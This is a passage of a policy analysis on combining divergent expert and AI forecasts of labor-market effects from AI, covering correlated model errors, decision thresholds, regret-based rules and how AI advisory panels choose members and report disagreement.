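AI models learn from text that people wrote, and many forecasting systems also read current news and market prices. On ForecastBench, entrants see the current price from a prediction market or forecasting site for some of the events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

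Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 ForecastBench entries, almost all of them AI systems, against those prices. Copying the price would have done significantly better than 442 of them, and none did demonstrably better than the price. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price would have scored about 71. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 when they saw it, so most of these simple models' skill came from the people who had set the price. More advanced systems do much better than these models without prices. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.085 for its system with web search but no prices, compared with 0.096 for the price itself.

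An AI forecast can improve a human one even when the AI is less accurate on its own. On heavily traded prediction markets, the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. The best mix, which gave the price 67% of the weight and the AI 33%, scored 0.106.

Asking several AI models instead of one adds less than it seems to. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 settled questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that value, the formula makes three models worth

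3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 opinions

This probably understates their value, because Spiro measured errors against the outcomes, which all forecasters share. For the same reason, the gap between 0.77 and the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro quotes for human forecasters may partly reflect how earlier researchers measured the human correlation. The models in the study are old, but the problem doesn't seem to be going away with better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

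Spiro also compared the subjects on which AI and human forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The biases in human forecasts from before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the AI models' biases, which suggests that the models picked them up from human writing. This is weak evidence because it rests on only five subject areas. Human forecasts on Metaculus didn't clearly show any influence from AI, though the study was too small to rule it out. Younger experts who consult AI before answering a survey may already have let its answers influence their 40%.

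In the invented example, suppose an AI system has studied the labor market and forecasts 20%. Counting it equally with the two cohorts gives (40% + 10% + 20%) / 3 = 23%. Now suppose the AI has instead read the panel's results and repeats the average over people, 32.5%. The same calculation gives 27.5%, which is 2.5 points above the two cohorts' average of 25%. The AI has contributed no information, but the pooled forecast rises because its answer reintroduces the weighting by headcount that weighting by cohort was meant to remove.

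Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. An analyst could also hide the panel's forecasts from the AI, but that wouldn't remove what the AI learned in training. A better check would be to have the AI and both cohorts answer the same questions and, after the questions resolve, see whether the AI's errors are in the same direction as either cohort's.

### Choosing a rule

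The following procedure uses whatever evidence is available and falls back on equal weights where there is none.

1. **Pick the rule before seeing the forecasts.** With answers from 12% to 40% on offer, anyone who chooses afterwards can find a respectable rule for almost any number they would like to report.
2. **Decide what the number is for.** To report what the field thinks, reweight the replies to match the field. To estimate what will happen, ignore the field's age structure.
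3. **Group people by what they share.** That may be a training period, but it may also be an employer or a small set of influential papers. Give each group weight according to its effective number of opinions, and try correlations between 0.1 and 0.5 if there is no data to estimate them from.
4. **Look for settled questions on the same subject.** If there are only a few, use them to drop people who did very badly, and otherwise leave the weights alone. If there are dozens of unrelated ones, set weights by performance, then move them halfway back to equal. Count questions with a common cause as fewer questions.
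5. **Extremize only from a starting estimate.** The estimate should come from before the experts' forecasts, for instance from how often participation has moved that far in the past. If nobody can defend one, skip this step.
6. **Add AI systems as one voice.** Get their forecasts without showing them the panel's, take the median of a few models from different developers, and count the result as a single group.
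7. **Repeat the calculation with other plausible assumptions.** Report the spread along with the answer.

The invented example has no track record, starting estimate or AI forecast, so steps 4, 5 and 6 don't apply. A correlation of 0.3 in both cohorts gives a forecast of 26%, and letting the two correlations differ gives forecasts from 17% to 34%. If the analyst had enough settled questions to justify weights of 77 to 23, moving them halfway to equal would make them about 63 to 37, and the forecast would be 29%. The 26% and 29% forecasts are well below the 40% that most of the panel gave, and more than double the older experts' 10%.

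## What should policymakers do when the cohorts still disagree?

Policymakers need to settle the disagreement between the younger experts, who say 40%, and the older ones, who say 10%, only if the two forecasts would lead to different decisions.

### When does the split change the decision?

A precaution is worth taking when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost. If the event has probability *p*, the expected saving is *p* × loss × share of the loss prevented, so the rule is to act when

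*p* > cost / (loss × share of loss prevented)

Suppose a fall in participation below 55% would cost the country $800 billion if nobody prepared for it. The table applies the rule to three invented precautions, each judged on its own.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly data on displaced workers and a draft law on emergency benefits | $2 billion | 5%, or $40 billion | 5% |
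| Retraining, plus wage insurance that tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs | $60 billion | 25%, or $200 billion | 30% |
| A permanent income guarantee | $200 billion | 50%, or $400 billion | 50% |

Both cohorts favor the first precaution and neither favors the third, so policymakers can decide on those two without combining the forecasts.

Whether to fund the retraining program depends on the pooling rule, because the program is worth funding only if the pooled forecast exceeds 30%. Of the six rules in the previous section, only the median (40%) and the average over people (32.5%) give forecasts above that, while the other four give between 12% and 25%. The pooled forecast is 10% plus 30 percentage points times the younger cohort's weight, so it exceeds 30% only if that cohort gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Weighting people equally gives the younger cohort 75%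 of the weight, and weighting cohorts equally gives it 50%.

If the pooled forecast is close to the threshold, choosing wrongly costs little on average. The program has an expected net benefit of $5 billion at 32.5% and an expected net loss of $10 billion at 25%, both small next to its cost. The expected losses are larger if one cohort is right. Funding the program loses $40 billion on average if the older cohort is right, and refusing to fund it gives up $20 billion on average if the younger cohort is right.

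The other numbers in the rule can matter as much as the forecast. Money is worth more in a crisis. If a dollar saved in a crisis is worth two in normal times, the threshold for retraining drops to 15%, and five of the six pooling rules would favor retraining.

The cohorts may also disagree about whether a precaution works, and asking only for the probability of the fall would not reveal this. Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change the odds. Suppose the younger experts expect AI to take over the new jobs as well, so that retraining prevents only 10% of the loss. Their threshold becomes 60 / 80 = 75%, and they oppose the program despite their high forecast. If the older experts think retraining would prevent 80% of the loss, their threshold is 60 / 640 = 9.4%, and they support it.

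### Choosing without trusting a probability

One approach doesn't use probabilities. For each outcome, policymakers work out how much worse each choice would be than the best choice for that outcome, a difference called the regret. They then pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Regret if participation falls below 55% | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fund retraining | $0 | $60 billion |
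| Don't fund it | $200 billion − $60 billion = $140 billion | $0 |

The largest regret from funding is $60 billion, and the largest from not funding is $140 billion, so under this rule policymakers would fund the program. But with two choices and two outcomes, following the rule means funding any precaution that costs less than half of the loss it would prevent, just as someone would who thought the event had a 50% chance. Policymakers would therefore fund retraining even if all sixty experts put the chance at 1%.

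Adding an option that nobody wants can also change which option the rule favors. Suppose a tax break for companies that automate would gain the country $100 billion if participation holds up and add $200 billion to the loss if it doesn't. The tax break has the largest worst regret of the three options, $340 billion, so the rule excludes it. But adding it raises the worst regret from funding retraining to $160 billion, because funding would leave the country $160 billion worse off than the tax break if participation holds up. The worst regret from doing nothing is still $140 billion, so the rule now favors doing nothing.

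A better version measures regret against each cohort's forecast. Funding loses $40 billion on average if the older group is right, and not funding loses $20 billion if the younger group is right, so not funding is the better choice under this rule. A program one-third the size would do better than either if its benefits shrank in proportion, because its regret would be about $13 billion whichever group was right.

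This version is equivalent to comparing the threshold with the midpoint between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is 25% here, so no other forecasts on the panel affect the result. If one more expert joined and forecast 80%, the midpoint would rise to 45% and policymakers following the rule would fund the full program.

### Preparing now and deciding later

Policymakers often have a third choice, which is to prepare cheaply and launch the full program only if an agreed sign appears. Suppose preparation costs $5 billion, and launching after a period of rapid AI progress costs the usual $60 billion but prevents only 20% of the loss ($160 billion) because the program starts late. The table gives the expected net benefit of each plan, using the probabilities from the two versions of the dispute. In both versions, the younger group gives rapid progress a 50% chance and, if that happens,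 a fall in participation an 80% chance.

| Plan | Younger group | Older group, if the dispute is about capabilities | Older group, if it is about effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the program now | +$20 billion | −$40 billion | −$40 billion |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Prepare now, launch if AI progress is rapid | +$29 billion | +$3.5 billion | −$19 billion |

If the dispute is about capabilities, both groups prefer the third plan, although they still disagree just as much about 2040. If it is about effects, the older group rejects that plan, because rapid progress wouldn't convince them that the program was needed. The sign would then have to come from the labor market, such as a rise in the number of displaced workers still without a job after a year.

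The main objection to waiting is that signs from the labor market arrive late. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers can act now on insufficient evidence or wait until it may be too late. In the invented example, the younger group would prefer to fund the program at once if delay cut the share of the loss prevented below about 17%. They might well expect such a drop if no one acts until participation starts falling. A recession could also set off the alarm even if AI played no part.

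Sarma and colleagues recommend timing each action by the evidence that matters for it. They think workforce policy can respond to observed effects such as displacement, while safety and security measures should follow what AI systems can do. They suggest two signs that would undermine plans based on slow progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second would be hard to use because AI companies are best placed to measure it, and Sarma and colleagues note that competition and fear of regulation may make them reluctant to share the figure. Benchmark scores are easier to get, but leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years, so a trigger tied to one could soon be useless.

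The cruxes from the adversarial collaboration are good candidates for triggers, as long as people on both sides have said in advance how each answer would change their forecasts. The legislature should also approve the funding when it approves the trigger. Otherwise the cohorts will have the same argument when the trigger is met, with less time to settle it.

Policymakers can also hedge by taking steps they can undo. For example, a wage insurance scheme could expire after three years unless lawmakers renew it. But people who receive the payments will lobby to keep them, so the scheme may not be reversible in practice. Waiting can also have irreversible effects if workers who lose their jobs early never return to the labor force.

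Defense planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts the same way, as scenarios to plan for. This is good advice for cheap preparations. But a budget can't cover every plausible scenario, so governments still have to judge how likely each one is when deciding how much to spend on it.

### How advisory panels handle disagreement

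Governments mostly hear from AI experts through advisory panels. Three recent ones differ a good deal in how they choose members.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations, plus a separate writing group | 40 members | 60 members |
| Who chooses them | Governments and organizations nominate the advisers, and the chair picks the writers | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
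| Is career stage a criterion? | No | No | Not by name |
| Where does disagreement appear? | In the text, with dissent in footnotes or an appendix | In the text, which reflects "broad consensus" | Majority votes on alerts about AI models |

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the rules for the first edition. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on content. The report should explain where and why experts disagree, and advisers who still object to a near-final draft can have their views noted. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the advisers gave only technical feedback.

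Reports that follow these rules describe disagreement but don't measure it. According to techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, the 2024 interim version reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress most likely, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible. Those views are compatible, since someone can think a slowdown most likely and still give extremely rapid progress a 20% chance. A reader can't tell how many experts held each view or what odds they had in mind.

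The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) call for members with outstanding expertise and an interdisciplinary perspective. They also call for a balance of geography and gender, with no more than two members from the same country or institution. More than 2,600 people applied, and the United Nations' *FAQ* lists 19 women and 21 men as members. Some are early in their careers for such a body, including two assistant professors listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Adji Bousso Dieng of Princeton and Mennatallah El-Assady of ETH Zürich. But the rules would allow a later panel made up entirely of people near retirement.

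The UN panel's members broadly agreed on its July report, though nobody had to endorse every point. The report states that current research allows no clear conclusion about how AI will affect the labor market. It adds that forecasts of economy-wide gains diverge because they rest on different assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI and how many new tasks appear. That would help the government economist in the invented example understand why the experts disagree, but it doesn't help with a decision that depends on whether the chance is above 30%.

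Bengio is also one of the UN panel's two co-chairs, so if the two reports agree, a minister should not count them as two fully independent opinions.

The EU panel mainly helps enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) requires a doctorate or equivalent experience and "proven scientific impact". That favors people who have had time to build a record, although the call also asks for up-to-date expertise. Candidates can't work for AI companies, which protects the panel from conflicts of interest but probably excludes many younger people who use the newest systems every day. The AI professionals in Karger and colleagues' survey were mostly under 45.

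The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the sixty appointments in June. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of members to support a formal alert about a risky AI model. If each member votes according to their own forecast, a majority vote amounts to comparing the median forecast with the threshold. The larger cohort would therefore win every vote that splits the two.

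Only a third of the panel's members, or twenty people, need to support a request for information from an AI company, though the EU's AI Office must also approve it. Setting a lower bar for a less burdensome step follows the same logic as the decision threshold, and it gives a sizable minority cohort some influence. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions, except for confidential material, but the required disclosures don't include vote counts or minority views. It also publishes members' CVs, so anyone could work out the panel's mix of career stages.

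### What food safety does differently

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, published guidance in 2014 on eliciting numerical judgments from experts when data are missing, such as how far a plant disease will spread. Staff list the kinds of knowledge the question needs and look for people who have them. The experts then practice giving probabilities and state their uncertainty as a range of values with a probability attached to each part.

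The guidance describes three ways to get from individual answers to one distribution:

- **Sheffield method:** the experts answer separately, discuss their reasons with a facilitator, and agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
- **Cooke's classical model:** the analyst weights the experts by how well they did on seed questions.
- **Delphi method:** the experts answer in writing over several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise. The analyst then averages the final answers.

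The methods would handle the split between cohorts differently. In a Sheffield discussion, junior experts might defer to a famous professor, which a good facilitator has to prevent. Delphi's anonymity removes most of the pressure to defer. Cooke's method ignores status, but it needs seed questions relevant to forecasting AI and jobs in 2040, and these are hard to find.

EFSA's approach gives policymakers a number they can compare with a threshold, which none of the three AI panels' rules require. It is slower and more expensive than summarizing experts' views in words, so it makes sense mainly when a large decision depends on the answer. But the final distribution can hide a split. A minister who sees only "25%" can't tell whether everyone said 25% or the panel divided into two camps.

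### Should anyone ask experts for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues would object to using EFSA's approach for AI. They think surveys that ask for predictions hide how much researchers' opinions vary, and they draw on research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. They want policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones.

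A single median hides the diversity of experts' forecasts, but publishing every forecast would show it. Forty-five answers of 40% and fifteen of 10%, for example, show a clear split. Questions that don't ask for probabilities can hide just as much. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The 51% could include people who expect it in 2030 and people who expect it in 2130.

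The usual reply to their argument is that decisions require a probability. A government that pays $60 billion for retraining is acting as if the chance of the fall is above 30%, and one that refuses is acting as if it is below 30%. The decision depends on that probability whether or not the government states it, and an unstated probability is harder to challenge.

Knowing how to build AI systems gives a researcher no special insight into how retired workers or labor courts will behave in 2040. The people who write forecasting questions also choose which dangers get numbers, and therefore attention. Policymakers could sensibly start with open questions about what matters, as O'Donovan and colleagues did, and then ask for probabilities only where a decision depends on one. An expert who finds "37%" absurdly precise could still say whether the chance is above or below a decision threshold of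 30%, and that may be all the policymaker needs.

### Reserving seats or checking records

The best argument for reserving panel seats for people at different career stages is that different cohorts may make different mistakes. Suppose errors within a cohort have a correlation of 0.3 and errors in different cohorts are unrelated. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, sixty people from one cohort are then worth 3.2 independent opinions, and thirty from each of two cohorts are worth 6.2. Even ten from each are worth 5.4, more than sixty from one.

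The benefit of mixing cohorts shrinks quickly if people in different cohorts also share mistakes. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the mixed panel of sixty is equivalent to only 3.8 independent opinions. The surveys of AI researchers found small differences between career stages and much larger ones within them, so a shared mistake is more likely than the first calculation assumes. Reserving seats by employer or research field might add more variety. Reserving them by cohort also encourages members to speak for their generation, and the EU panel must already include at least one qualified member from each of about thirty countries.

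Fairness is a separate argument for reserved seats. People starting their careers will live with the results of today's AI policy for longer, and they may weigh the risks differently. This is a reason to give them a say over goals, but it isn't evidence that their forecasts are better.

Choosing members by forecasting record has better evidence behind it, because past accuracy predicts future accuracy and years of experience barely do. The EU call counts forecasting of AI capabilities as relevant expertise but doesn't request applicants' forecasting records. Still, most scientists have no scored forecasts, and most existing records cover events only months or a few years away. An advisory panel also needs people who can test a model or interpret a safety case, and a superforecaster may not be able to do either.

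Panels could build their own record of forecasting accuracy by having members answer forty questions with set resolution dates when they join, such as what share of companies will be using AI agents in a year. With the EU's two-year terms, most of the outcomes would be known before anyone came up for renewal. The scores would be too noisy to rank members, but they would show whether the panel as a whole, or one cohort within it, tends to expect too much or too little. Some eminent people might refuse to join if they were going to be scored, so keeping individual scores private would help.

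### One number or each group's forecasts

A panel that has collected probabilities still has to decide how to report them, and a single figure can badly misrepresent a divided group. In Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 46% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of countries and other groups. Few were in between. Brandt and Segal think the split probably reflects incompatible views about whether better AI will keep requiring enormous computing power.

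Averaging the *outcomes* these experts expect would describe a future with a moderate number of AI powers, which hardly any of them believe in. Averaging their *probabilities* avoids this. If every expert were certain of their answer, it would give a 46% chance of one future and a 54% chance of the other. Similarly, if the younger experts expect participation in 2040 to be about 56% and the older ones about 62%, reporting 59% would suggest an outcome that neither group thinks likely. Combining their full distributions would keep both peaks.

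Publishing each cohort's distribution also helps officials who face different decisions. The department considering the $2 billion precaution can see that both cohorts' forecasts are above its threshold, and the one considering the income guarantee can see that neither is. An average of 25% would lead both departments to the right choices, but wouldn't show them that each choice holds under either cohort's forecast.

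Reporting the cohorts' forecasts separately has drawbacks. Ministers can quote whichever group suits them, and a chart comparing young and old experts could prompt headlines about a generational war that the surveys don't support. Fifteen older members of a known panel might also be able to guess each other's answers, which could bring back the pressure that anonymity removes.

Sarma and colleagues want panels to make clear whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. That suggests grouping forecasts by reason instead of by age, for example by separating people who expect rapid AI progress from those who don't. The panel could then publish one pooled forecast, using a rule it had announced beforehand, along with every anonymous answer and the main reason for it. If each answer also showed roughly when the expert trained, such as before or after 2012, readers could still check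 for a cohort effect.
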